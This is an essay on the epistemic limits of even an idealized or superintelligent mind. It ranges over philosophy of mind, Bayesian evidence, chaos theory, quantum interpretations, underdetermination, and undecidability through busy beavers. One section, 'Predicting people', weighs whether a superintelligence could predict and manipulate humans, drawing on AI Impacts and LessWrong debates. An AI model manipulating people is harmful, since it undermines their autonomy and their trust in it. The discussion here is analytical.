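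A table is a good test of both proposals. Suppose some particles are arranged in the shape of a table. Is there a table as well as the particles? The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued in 1990 that there isn't, because particles make up a further object only when their activity constitutes a life. On his view, there are particles and cats but no tables. Other philosophers hold that *any* things make up a further object, so there is an object consisting of your left shoe and the moon. Both sides agree about where every particle is, so Laplace's data would not settle the argument.

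Wittgenstein's rule doesn't help here, because the dispute is partly about whether there is a real question. Carnap would say that within our everyday framework there are obviously tables, and that whether to keep talking in this way is up to us. More recently, Eli Hirsch has taken a similar view, arguing that the two sides use "there is" differently and that each could translate what the other says. Theodore Sider disagrees. He argues that one way of using "there is" matches the structure of reality better than the others, and that we can use the words in that way to ask whether there are tables.

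Carnap's distinction therefore dissolves the dispute only if no framework fits reality better than its rivals, which Sider denies. An unlimited mind would have to settle this before it knew whether it had a question to answer or a decision to make. It might be able to do so by reasoning alone, since neither side expects observation to help. Philosophers similarly disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis and some moral questions have answers.

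### Concepts out of reach

A question may have a determinate answer that a mind can never reach because the mind cannot form the concepts needed to state it. Mary, in her black-and-white room, lacked the concept of what red is like, but she could acquire it by walking outside. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that humans lack the concepts needed to explain consciousness and have no way to acquire them. He called this *cognitive closure*.

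McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness. We might hope to discover this property through introspection or by studying the brain with our senses and instruments. But introspection shows us our experiences and nothing about the brain. When we study the brain, we observe only things in space, and none of them looks like an explanation of feeling. Scientists do introduce concepts for things they can't observe, but McGinn thinks they do this by extending concepts of what they can observe, so any theory that starts from observations of the brain will contain only physical concepts.

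McGinn's argument goes further than du Bois-Reymond's because it gives a reason why we fail to conceive of a connection. Its weakest part is the claim about how scientists form new concepts. Physicists arrived at the concept of a particle's quantum state, which is not much like anything we perceive. McGinn needs to show that consciousness would require a concept even further from what we perceive, and one we could never form.

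The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar conclusion from how children learn. In the 1970s he distinguished *problems*, which we can hope to solve with the ideas we are able to form, from *mysteries*, which are permanently beyond us. He argued that children learn a language so quickly because they are born with a structure that steers them towards some grammars, and that the same structure must make other grammars hard or impossible to learn. He thinks our ability to form scientific theories has limits for the same reason. A rat can learn to run many mazes, but not one that requires it to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. An evolved mind plausibly has some limits of this kind, but the comparison with rats doesn't show where ours are.

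Both treat closure as relative to a kind of mind. McGinn thought that a mind built differently might find the link between brain and consciousness unremarkable. So even if he is right about humans, his case is a counterexample to the claim about an unlimited mind only if a mind can have unlimited speed and memory and still lack the concepts it needs.

### Deutsch's argument that minds differ only in speed and memory

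David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, thinks that nothing explicable is beyond us. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). If our brains lack only speed and memory, he argues, we can make up for that with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If Rees means that we are unable *in kind* to understand what some other intelligence can, Deutsch considers this just another claim that the world is not explicable, which he regards as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

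The part about speed and memory relies on the fact that a single Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine if it receives that program as data. As Deutsch says in an interview with Naval, aliens' computers could be faster and have more memory than ours, but they couldn't compute anything ours cannot, unless current physics is wrong. So if an alien's thinking is a computation, a person with enough paper and time could carry it out by hand.

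Several people in the forum thread doubt that this person would understand the alien's thoughts. One says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, and still be unable to say anything meaningful about the result. Another compares the person to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who follows instructions for answering questions in Chinese without knowing the language. Any understanding would belong to the whole system of person, paper and instructions.

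One of Deutsch's own examples supports the view that being able to run any program is not the same as being able to understand what it does. He describes rows of dominoes that fall in a way that depends on whether a number is prime. Someone could follow every domino and correctly predict that a certain one will never fall, without knowing that prime numbers are the reason. Deutsch uses this to show that prediction is not explanation, and the same reasoning applies to running a program without understanding it.

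Deutsch therefore needs to show that people are universal *explainers* as well as universal computers, and for this he relies on the charge of supernaturalism. McGinn can answer that he considers the link between brain and consciousness entirely natural and thinks some other kind of mind could grasp it. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch would reply that humans, unlike chimpanzees, are general explainers. The best evidence for this is how far science has already gone beyond anything our ancestors needed. But as one participant in the thread points out, if there is something humans cannot think of, we can't think of it to check. We could at most notice that we remain confused.

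Another objection is that human memory is finite, which may limit which theories we can entertain as well as how quickly we reach them. Notes help, but a person can check every line of a long argument without grasping the whole. One participant accepts that he could come to understand anything if extra hardware slowly became part of his mind, but adds that this future self might be unable to explain it to his present self.

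If Deutsch is right, a machine far more capable than humans would have no ideas that we could not in principle understand, though following one might take longer than a human life. Deutsch also guessed that every true AI would be a person, and that chatbots would not become one by getting better at imitating us. AI systems have since solved open problems that had defeated human mathematicians, which is hard to dismiss as imitation. But humans had framed those problems, so the solutions are little evidence about questions that humans cannot frame.

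### What we cannot even imagine

Wolpert, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, is interested in those questions. He points out that a paramecium cannot even conceive of a question, let alone answer one about physics. He asks whether there are ideas we can never have that are as basic as the idea of a question and as necessary for understanding reality. He sets aside limits such as Gödel's because we can describe them.

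Wolpert bases one argument on evolution. Brains use a great deal of energy, so we should expect natural selection to have given us little more intelligence than our ancestors needed. He also applies Laplace's rule for estimating the next case from a run of earlier ones. Every other species that has lived on Earth lacked the abilities needed to understand reality fully, so we very probably lack them too. Wolpert admits that this estimate is crude. It treats humans as just another species, when the dispute is about whether language and science have given us those abilities.

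Wolpert has a more original argument about the form of our knowledge. Every mathematical proof and physical theory that humans have written is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, as is every sentence of human language. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the tool we evolved for talking to each other could also express all of reality. He thinks it at least as likely that we fail to notice what it leaves out. Mathematicians do study infinitely long sentences, but they define and reason about them in finite ones, and Wolpert says that this only lets them refer to such things, not grasp them.

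Mathematics gives this some support. There are more real numbers than finite strings of symbols, so no language like ours can have a name for every number. But that doesn't show that any law of nature or explanation is left out. A short sentence can state a law that covers infinitely many cases, and physics has been very successful with laws stated this briefly. Wolpert accepts that his argument may be incomplete because his own essay is a finite string of symbols.

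If he or McGinn is right, unlimited computing power is not enough to make a mind unlimited. A Turing machine could run every possible program in turn, a little at a time, and some of those programs might have the concepts needed for an answer, but the machine would still need a way to recognise which ones. The ideal reasoner avoids this problem only if we also define it as able to form any concept.

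Wolpert expects our successors, including AIs, to conceive of more than we can. He proposes asking them whether there are things we can never conceive of. We could understand a "yes" and still have no idea what those things are.

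## Answers that the available evidence does not contain

A mind can have every concept it needs and still lack evidence. Chalmers's ideal reasoner avoids this problem because Chalmers gives it the basic facts. Any other mind has to start from its observations, which limit what it can work out, even with perfect reasoning.

### How much an observation can show

Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, gives the effect that evidence should have on the odds between two hypotheses, A and B:

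odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose DNA left by a burglar matches Adam and Ben, who are identical twins. Adam lives nearby, so before the test the detective thought him three times as likely as Ben to be the burglar. A standard DNA test would give the same match whichever twin was there, so the odds stay at three to one. A cleverer detective can't improve on this by thinking harder about the match or repeating the test.

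Different evidence could change the odds. Say the burglar also wrote a note with the left hand, which Adam would do 10 per cent of the time and Ben 90 per cent. The fraction is now 1/9, which makes Ben three times as likely as Adam. The detective could also sequence both twins' entire genomes and look for a rare mutation that only one has. Intelligence helps a great deal, because a clever detective is more likely to think of a test on which the twins differ, but somebody still has to do the test.

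We can also measure how much evidence an answer needs. If there are a million equally likely suspects, the best yes-or-no clue divides them in half, which provides one *bit* of information. Twenty halvings are enough to single out one suspect, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. After only ten such clues, nearly a thousand suspects remain, and no reasoner has grounds to prefer one of them. Asking about a single suspect ("Was it suspect 412,007?") could identify the culprit at once, but it almost certainly won't. This limit applies to all four kinds of unlimited reasoner, even an oracle that knows which programs stop, because that knowledge is not evidence about who was in the house.

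### How far a little evidence can go

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) accepts this limit but argues that it is far higher than people expect. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligent AI, imagines a world where the average person has an IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to change brightness, timed so that the changes reach Earth one second apart. After six weeks, people have received about 4.2 million bits. They notice that the pattern nearly repeats at regular intervals, work out that it is a picture, and develop a theory that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later and fits the theory. They have to revise their physics after the third, but by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

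Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein was far from using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely hypothesis.

That is plausible if it means only that the theory would be among the candidates. A mind with enough computing power could write down Einstein's equations without seeing an apple, by listing every short set of equations. It needs observations to tell which equations are right, and three frames help little with that. Gravity between two apples half a metre apart would move each of them about a thousandth of the width of an atom in a tenth of a second, which is too little for a webcam to record. The frames would therefore look the same whether all masses attract each other and there is a planet below, or things here accelerate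 downwards, so they don't change the relative odds of the two explanations.

Astronomers found better evidence in 1919 by travelling to a total eclipse and measuring how far the sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicts twice as much bending as Newton's. A much stronger reasoner would still need some experiments, though Yudkowsky is probably right that it would need far fewer than physicists have done.

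### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Better measurement usually brings better predictions, but for some systems the improvement is tiny. A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its state grow exponentially. An initial error δ that grows at the rate λ becomes about δe^(λt) after a time t. A forecast fails when the error reaches Δ, the largest we can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the *prediction horizon*:

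t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. If our instruments become a thousand times more precise, the error needs about ten extra doublings to grow back to its old size, so we gain about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. To gain a year, we would have to reduce the initial error by a factor of about 10⁵⁵.

Laplace may have been right that earlier events fix the path of every molecule of air, but *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) emphasises that determinism and predictability are different. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) gives an example from the physicist Michael Berry. If we knew everything about a box of gas but left out the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe, our predictions would fail after about fifty collisions between molecules.

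*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius, that stand 5 cm apart. If the ball is slightly off its expected path, it hits the curved edge of a disk at a slightly different angle, and the bounce doubles that difference. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, it is at least five times as far off course. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm in 12 bounces, and then nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

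Heninger says this limit holds for any intelligence, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to fix the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. That is too strict, because the principle matters much less for heavy objects. The detectors that discovered gravitational waves measure mirror movements far smaller than an atom. For an 80-gram ball that bounces ten times a second, the uncertainty principle alone would allow predictions of roughly 22 bounces. Greater precision still adds little, since predicting those ten extra bounces requires measurements about ten million times better.

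Weather may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula holds only while errors are very small, and that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a stricter limit in 1969. Air contains eddies of many sizes, and the small ones change faster. An error in the smallest eddies soon spreads to eddies twice as large, then to the next size up. If the last step, to the largest eddies, takes a day, the step before it takes about 0.63 days, the one before that 0.40, and so on. Even infinitely many steps add up to only 2.7 days, so on this account better measurement cannot extend the forecast past a fixed limit.

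In real air the series stops because friction smooths out the smallest eddies, and below that size better measurement could help again. But Valadão and colleagues' formula implies that, in a typical wind, extending the forecast by even the time the largest eddies take to turn over would require reducing the error by a factor with more than 13,000 zeros. The random motion of molecules would swamp any measurement long before it became that precise.

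Meteorologists have usually put the limit for weather forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge this figure in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They adjusted the starting data of GraphCast, an AI weather model, for dates throughout 2020 until its forecasts matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. With these adjustments, the average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

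These were not real forecasts, because Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to choose the starting data, which in effect gave the model part of the answer. The adjustments also partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults, since they reduced its error at four days by 62 per cent but that of a different model by only 21 per cent. Still, the experiment is decent evidence that the atmosphere's large patterns can be predicted more than two weeks ahead if someone can find the right starting data without hindsight, though it doesn't suggest that they can be predicted indefinitely far ahead.

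A machine that cannot make detailed forecasts beyond a certain time could still answer many questions about what happens after it. It could not predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year, but it could give the chance of rain there on an average April day. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable. They add that some systems can switch unpredictably between different kinds of behaviour, which makes even the statistics hard to predict.

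### Predicting people

Heninger and Johnson are most interested in whether a superintelligence could predict people. They think it plausible that chaos in the brain amplifies uncertainty about atoms into uncertainty about what people will do. This would make people harder to manipulate, since manipulation works better when the manipulator knows how someone will respond.

*Chaos in Humans* (2023), from AI Impacts, which also published their essay, reviews the evidence for chaos in the brain. Single neurons can behave chaotically in conditions close to those in a living animal. The retina responds in the same way to every flash of a slowly flashing light. Above nine flashes a second, its pattern of responses repeats every two flashes, above twelve it repeats every four, and above fifteen it becomes chaotic. Recordings of the whole brain are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, but researchers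 disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise.

The argument works only if small disturbances among atoms carry through every level up to behaviour. If some level averages them out, as a thermometer averages out the motion of molecules, they never reach the person's decisions. AI Impacts acknowledges that this chain is hard to demonstrate, but still concludes that nobody could *completely* predict or control a brain. That is very likely true, but weak. You may know that a friend will come to work on Monday and order the soup without knowing when any of her neurons will fire. Chaos is a better reason to doubt that a machine could predict her exact words next month than to doubt that it could predict her vote.

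### Steering instead of predicting

Both essays also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where many readers thought the essays had missed the point. The first person to reply to Heninger and Johnson argued that intelligence is about making the outcomes you want more likely, not about passively predicting things. People deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by preparing for whatever comes.

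A longer reply to Heninger's *You can't predict a game of pinball* argued that the limit of 12 bounces has almost no bearing on how high experts can score because, as Heninger admits, they avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on the flippers and sending it up ramps that bring it back. The critic added that quick reactions can replace long forecasts. For example, the plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fast control systems correct small deviations before they grow. *A duality principle for chaotic systems* raises the question of whether people could use a storm's sensitivity to small changes to make it less harmful.

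*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos made effective planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either. Showing that a machine could do little better than us would require showing that we have already found most of the regularities in the world, which nobody has done.

These replies are convincing about what a machine could do, and Heninger is wrong to suggest that people can't plan well without long-range predictions. The replies help less with what a machine could know. A machine that moves the ball with a magnet can tell you where the ball will be in a minute, because it can put it there, but it still can't tell you where the ball would have gone without the magnet. It also can't change the past or control a storm on a planet out of its reach.

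AI Impacts notes that control also requires corrections that come faster than the errors grow and are of the same kind as the disturbances. If the disturbances are movements of atoms inside someone's head, complete control would mean intervening at that scale. Manipulation doesn't require such precision, since, as one reader observed, ordinary people manipulate each other all the time.

### Quantum events and the open future

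Half of the atoms in a lump of radium will decay within about 1,600 years. Quantum mechanics predicts this very accurately, but it doesn't distinguish an atom that will decay this afternoon from one that will last another ten thousand years. Whether there is anything more to know depends on how we interpret the theory.

- On *collapse* interpretations, nothing fixes the time of decay in advance. The atom simply has a certain chance of decaying at each moment.
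- On the *de Broglie–Bohm* interpretation, particles always have exact positions, and these determine when the atom will decay. But on the standard version of the theory, nobody can learn the positions precisely enough to do better than the usual probabilities.
- On the *many-worlds* interpretation, proposed by Hugh Everett, the atom decays at different times in different branches of reality, so there is no single time to predict.

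Heninger thinks that predicting the outcome of a collapse, or which branch you should expect to find yourself in, is probably an unsolvable problem even for a superintelligence. "Unsolvable" fits the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation best, because there the answer already exists but the laws of physics prevent anyone from learning it. In collapse and many-worlds interpretations, there may be no fact to find out yet, and if so, a mind that can't answer isn't missing any information.

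That verdict on collapse depends on whether statements about the future are already true or false, a question Aristotle raised about a sea battle that might happen tomorrow. Some philosophers think that if nothing yet determines whether the battle will happen, the statement that it will is neither true nor false. Others think the statement is true today if the battle does happen tomorrow, even if nothing today determines that it will. If the second group is right, "When will this atom decay?" already has a definite answer that is missing from all the evidence in the present universe, although any machine that watches the atom for long enough can find it out.

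### Places and times out of reach

Waiting doesn't always help, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Light that leaves a galaxy today will never reach us if the galaxy is more than about 17 billion light years away. Telescopes can show us many such galaxies as they were billions of years ago, and a machine could make good guesses about how they have aged. But no experiment on Earth will ever reveal whether a particular star in one of them exploded today.

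Evidence about the past can also be lost. When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, the cell ends up the same whether it held a 0 or a 1 before, so examining it cannot reveal which it held. *The Structure of Opacity* argues more generally that a superintelligence could infer more from traces than we can but could not recover information that the world no longer contains.

It is less clear whether the world ever loses information. The basic laws of physics, as most physicists understand them, never turn two different states into the same state. Resetting a memory cell warms the computer very slightly, and the exact motion of the surrounding molecules still depends on what the cell held. When someone burns a letter, the smoke, ash and light together still carry a trace of every word. But the smoke mixes with the atmosphere, and if the letter was burned a century ago, the light that escaped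 into space is now a hundred light years away. No physically bounded machine can catch up with that light, so no such machine can in practice recover the letter.

People are often wrong about which records are beyond recovery. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal, and attempts to unroll them destroyed many. Researchers have since used X-ray scans and machine learning to detect the ink and read passages from scrolls that are still rolled up. The information had survived, but people had lacked the instruments and analysis to extract it. A far more capable machine would surely recover many more records that seem lost, but it could not recover the text of a scroll that left no accessible trace.

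### Rival theories that fit all the evidence

Even a mind that could observe everything observable might face two theories that predict the same observations. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. Isaac Newton believed in absolute space and thought that the centre of the solar system was at rest in it. But his laws imply that everything would look the same if the entire universe were drifting through absolute space at a steady speed, so no experiment could measure the drift. Most physicists now think that there is no absolute space, and so no drift to measure.

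A question can seem underdetermined by the evidence only because nobody has thought of the right experiment. In the 1930s Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr disagreed about whether quantum mechanics leaves out some facts about particles, and for decades this seemed to be a question for philosophers. In 1964 John Bell proved that a large class of theories, in which such facts exist and no influence travels faster than light, must disagree with quantum mechanics about certain measurements on pairs of particles. Physicists made the measurements, and the results agreed with quantum mechanics. Bell needed no new data to see that an experiment was possible, so a better reasoner might have seen it in 1935.

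Experiments may also be unable to settle which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. Some collapse theories predict slight effects that ordinary quantum mechanics does not, and physicists are looking for them. But de Broglie–Bohm and many-worlds, in their standard forms, predict the same results for every experiment, so no experiment can decide between them.

Hypotheses that make the same predictions can still differ in probability, however. Bertrand Russell imagined that the world sprang into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. This fits everything we observe as well as the ordinary view does, so observation doesn't change the odds between them, but one may have been far more probable from the start. *That Alien Message* appeals to *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method for assigning these starting probabilities. It roughly halves the probability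 of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest program that produces its predictions. If Russell's world takes a thousand more bits to specify, because the program has to list the fossils and memories instead of generating them from a history, the odds against it are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one.

If simplicity is a guide to truth, a perfect reasoner can therefore have good reason to believe that the past is real. Simplicity is less help in choosing between theories that are about equally simple, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and changing the language can reverse their ranking. For example, De Broglie–Bohm adds particles to the quantum state. Many-worlds does not add them, but its supporters have to explain why we see only one outcome. Physicists who favor one theory or the other disagree about which is simpler, and a machine would need some reason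 to prefer one way of measuring simplicity before it could decide.

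## Questions no single program can answer in every case

Someone who has the complete text of a program and its input has all the evidence there is about what the program will do, with no measurement errors or lost records. Yet work that Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

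If a program stops, anyone can find that out by running it for long enough. Programs that never stop are harder to identify, because a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

### Turing's proof

Programs are text, so a program can take another program, or even itself, as input. Suppose somebody offers us a program called `halts`. It takes a program *p* and an input *x*, and it always finishes. It outputs "yes" if *p* stops when given *x* and "no" if *p* runs forever. We can then use it to write another program:

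```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = "yes":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

Now we run `contrary` on its own text.

1. If `halts(contrary, contrary)` outputs "yes", then `contrary` loops forever, so the correct output was "no".
2. If it outputs "no", then `contrary` stops at once, so the correct output was "yes".
3. Either way, `halts` is wrong about this program.

The proof assumes nothing about how `halts` works, so it applies to every program anyone could offer. More memory or time would not help, since a Turing machine already has unlimited memory and time.

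Turing's own version was about machines that print endless strings of 0s and 1s. He showed that no program can find out in every case which programs go on printing digits forever. *Turing or Cantor* (Eberbach, 2026) quotes a faulty argument that Turing considered first. It starts with a list of all the endless strings that programs can print, and makes a new string by flipping the first digit of the first string, the second digit of the second, and so on. The new string differs from every string on the list, which seems to show that nobody can list them all. The mistake is to assume that a program could print the new string, because it would first have to find out which programs go on printing forever.

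His theorem does not identify any program whose behaviour is unknowable. Each candidate for `halts` has its own `contrary`, and another candidate may be right about that program. If we see `halts` output "no", we know that `contrary` stops. As with the twin primes, one of two trivial programs answers any single case correctly.

No single input is undecidable, which Eberbach misses when he proposes to rate problems by the percentage of their inputs that are undecidable. A better measure is the share of inputs that one program can get right, which can be nearly all of them. Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that for Turing machines whose tape has an end on one side, a single program can decide the halting problem for a share of machines that approaches 100 per cent as the machines get larger. This is possible because a typical random machine soon runs off the end of its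 tape. The hard cases can be very rare and still include the ones people care about.

In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, however the program is written. By *Rice's theorem*, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single program can tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

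One consequence is that no program can check every program for correctness, even when the job is as simple as doubling a number. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program *p* ever stops. We would write a new program that takes a number, runs *p*, and then outputs twice the number. The new program doubles numbers correctly exactly when *p* stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Any checker must therefore sometimes make a mistake or give no answer. Programmers can still prove that a particular program is correct, and often do.

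### Busy beavers

The mathematician Tibor Radó invented the busy beaver game in 1962 to give a simple example of something no program can compute. The game uses Turing machines with *n* internal states and a tape that starts with a 0 in every cell. At each step, a machine reads a cell, writes a 0 or a 1, moves one cell left or right, and either changes state or stops. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps taken by any *n*-state machine that eventually stops.

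There are only finitely many *n*-state machines, so each BB(*n*) is a definite whole number. But if a program could compute BB(*n*) for every *n*, we could use it to solve the halting problem for these machines. We would run an *n*-state machine for BB(*n*) steps, and if it was still going, we would know it never stops. Any number larger than BB(*n*) would also work, so BB(*n*) must eventually grow faster than every function a program can compute.

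The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó thought in 1963 that proving the fourth was hopeless with the methods of the time. Allen Brady published a proof twenty years later, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) that the fifth value is 47,176,870.

Most contributors to this proof were programmers or students with no academic post, and they worked together online. There are almost 17 trillion five-state machines, but leaving out duplicates reduced the number they had to examine to 181,385,789. They then had to show that each one either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops.

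Most of the proofs that a machine never stops used the kind of reasoning that shows why a bishop on a white square can never reach a black one. Each proof identified a set of situations that includes the machine's starting position, that no step leads out of, and in which the machine never stops. Programs settled all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Coq, a program that checks proofs, verified the whole argument.

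BB(6) is still unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a contributor known as mxdys found a machine in June 2025 that stops after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps. The double arrow means a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. The record is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the second tower's height is a third tower about eight tens high. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), even the much smaller bound from 2022 has more digits than the universe has atoms.

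On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed 608 six-state machines that nobody had settled, down from 1,618 a year earlier. According to its monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), AI solvers were a large factor in the rapid progress that September.

Antihydra is among the hardest of the remaining machines. It in effect starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops if the odd numbers in this sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. It almost certainly never stops. If each number were odd or even at random, like a coin toss, the chance of ever stopping would be about one in 10²¹ once twice the count of even numbers was 100 ahead of the count of odd ones. But the sequence is not random, and nobody has found a proof. So people have good reason to believe that Antihydra never stops, though Hilbert would not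 have accepted that the question was settled.

Other machines encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that stops only if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, which would refute Goldbach's conjecture. A 744-state machine stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. For large enough *n*, even the standard axioms of set theory are not enough to prove the value of BB(*n*).

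### Oracles for oracles

An oracle machine that can find out whether any ordinary program stops can compute BB(*n*) for every *n*. It queries the oracle about each *n*-state machine, runs the ones that stop, and outputs the length of the longest run.

But programs that use the oracle can also run forever, and the oracle only covers programs that don't use it. Suppose an oracle program could tell, for every oracle program, whether it stops. We could then write a version of `contrary` that also uses the oracle, and the same proof would lead to a contradiction. A stronger oracle could answer these questions, but programs that use the stronger oracle would have their own halting problem, and so on. Combining all these oracles into one doesn't help, because the combined oracle doesn't cover the programs that use it.

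For each family of yes-or-no questions with determinate answers, we can imagine an oracle that answers every question in it. But Turing's proof shows that no single oracle machine can answer the questions in every family.

An ideal reasoner that can complete infinitely many steps can solve the ordinary halting problem by running a program through all its steps and seeing whether it ever stopped. In 2000 Hamkins and Andy Lewis described exactly how a Turing machine could continue after infinitely many steps, and showed that no such machine can tell, for every machine of the same kind, whether it stops. An ideal reasoner that follows rules exact enough to write down as programs would probably have the same limit. A defender of the ideal reasoner could reply that it follows no such rules, as J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued even of human minds, but would then have to explain in some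 other way what it can do.

### Right without knowing it

In 1965 the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold independently studied programs that may change their answers. Here is one for the halting problem:

```
verdict(p, x):
    display "never stops"
    run p on x
    display "stops"
```

The display is right from the start if *p* never stops, and otherwise it is wrong until *p* stops and right from then on. So for every program and every input, the display changes at most once and is eventually right for good. This is consistent with Turing's theorem because someone watching a display that reads "never stops" can't tell whether it will change.

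The search for BB(5) went much like this. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps in 1989. In 2020 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured that this record was final because nobody had broken it in 30 years. The record was already correct, but the Coq proof that no machine could beat it came 35 years after the discovery.

He was correct, but a long wait is unreliable evidence. The record for six states stood from June 2010 until May 2022, when it jumped from a number with about 36,500 digits to a tower of more than fifteen tens. No program can calculate how long is long enough to wait for a machine with *n* states, because the results would be upper limits on BB(*n*).

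If we let programs like these change their answers any finite number of times, an ordinary computer can eventually give the right answer to exactly the same families of questions as a machine with an oracle for halting. But we wouldn't know when an answer was final. Some families are still out of reach. For example, no program eventually settles on the right answer, in every case, to whether a given program prints infinitely many 1s. The twin prime question belongs to this family, since a program can print a 1 each time it finds another pair.

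Whether this counts as answering depends on what we want from an answer. A mind that shows the right verdict but has no good reason to think that verdict is final has not answered the question in the sense that matters for the claim, even if it never makes another mistake.

### Could a physical machine do better?

Turing's proof applies to Turing machines. The claim that nobody could ever build a machine that solves problems Turing machines can't is a further claim about physics, which computer scientists call the *physical Church–Turing thesis*. Quantum computers don't contradict it, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, even if the simulation takes an extremely long time.

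General relativity poses a more serious challenge to this limit, at least on paper. In a *Malament–Hogarth spacetime*, named after David Malament and Mark Hogarth, a traveller can receive signals from all of a computer's infinite future within a finite time. The usual example is a rotating black hole. You leave a computer in orbit around it, set to run a program and send a signal if the program stops, and then you fall in. In the equations for an ideal black hole, light from the computer's entire future reaches you before you cross an inner boundary, after only a finite time on your watch. If no signal has arrived by then, you know the program never stops.

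This would solve the halting problem, but it is very unlikely to work. The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton, who studied such spacetimes in 1993, raised the problem that the energy of the signals reaching the traveller would grow without limit. That energy would kill the traveller and probably destroy the inner boundary as well. Real black holes are also expected to evaporate eventually. The computer would need unlimited memory and power, and it could never break down, since a broken computer doesn't send a signal either.

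Bulin (2025), in *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability*, claims to have a more general objection to all such machines. His theorem is that if a system's behaviour is uncomputable, but a program could compute it from the output of one part, then that part's output is uncomputable too. This is true because chaining two computable steps gives a computable result. But only physics can rule out the computer at the black hole, because the theorem allows that computer to be part of a system that does something uncomputable.

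Known physics suggests that real machines are even less powerful than Turing machines. A region of limited size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, so no machine within it can have a Turing machine's unlimited memory.

### Must language models make mistakes?

Since 2024, several papers have used arguments like Turing's to conclude that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, will always "hallucinate", which usually means stating falsehoods as fact. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with full proofs. Its first theorem is that for any list of models that a program can generate, there is a computable "ground truth" about which every model on the list is wrong at least once.

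The proof numbers the models and the questions, then defines the true answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number outputs. If question 1 is "What is the capital of France?" and model 1 outputs "Paris", then the "true" answer is somewhere other than Paris.

So the theorem shows that no list contains a model that would be right whatever the truth was. Chatbot users want to know the actual facts, and the proof doesn't rule out a model that is right about every fact anyone will ever ask about. Even if the truth were the one constructed in the proof, some program not on the list would get every answer right, because that truth is computable.

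Mohsin and colleagues' second theorem is that each model can be made wrong infinitely often. Their proof mistakenly matches question *k* with model *k* mod (*k* + 1), the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so each model gets only one guaranteed error. The proof is easy to repair by going through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that each comes up infinitely often. Even then, the "truth" is still made up to contradict the models.

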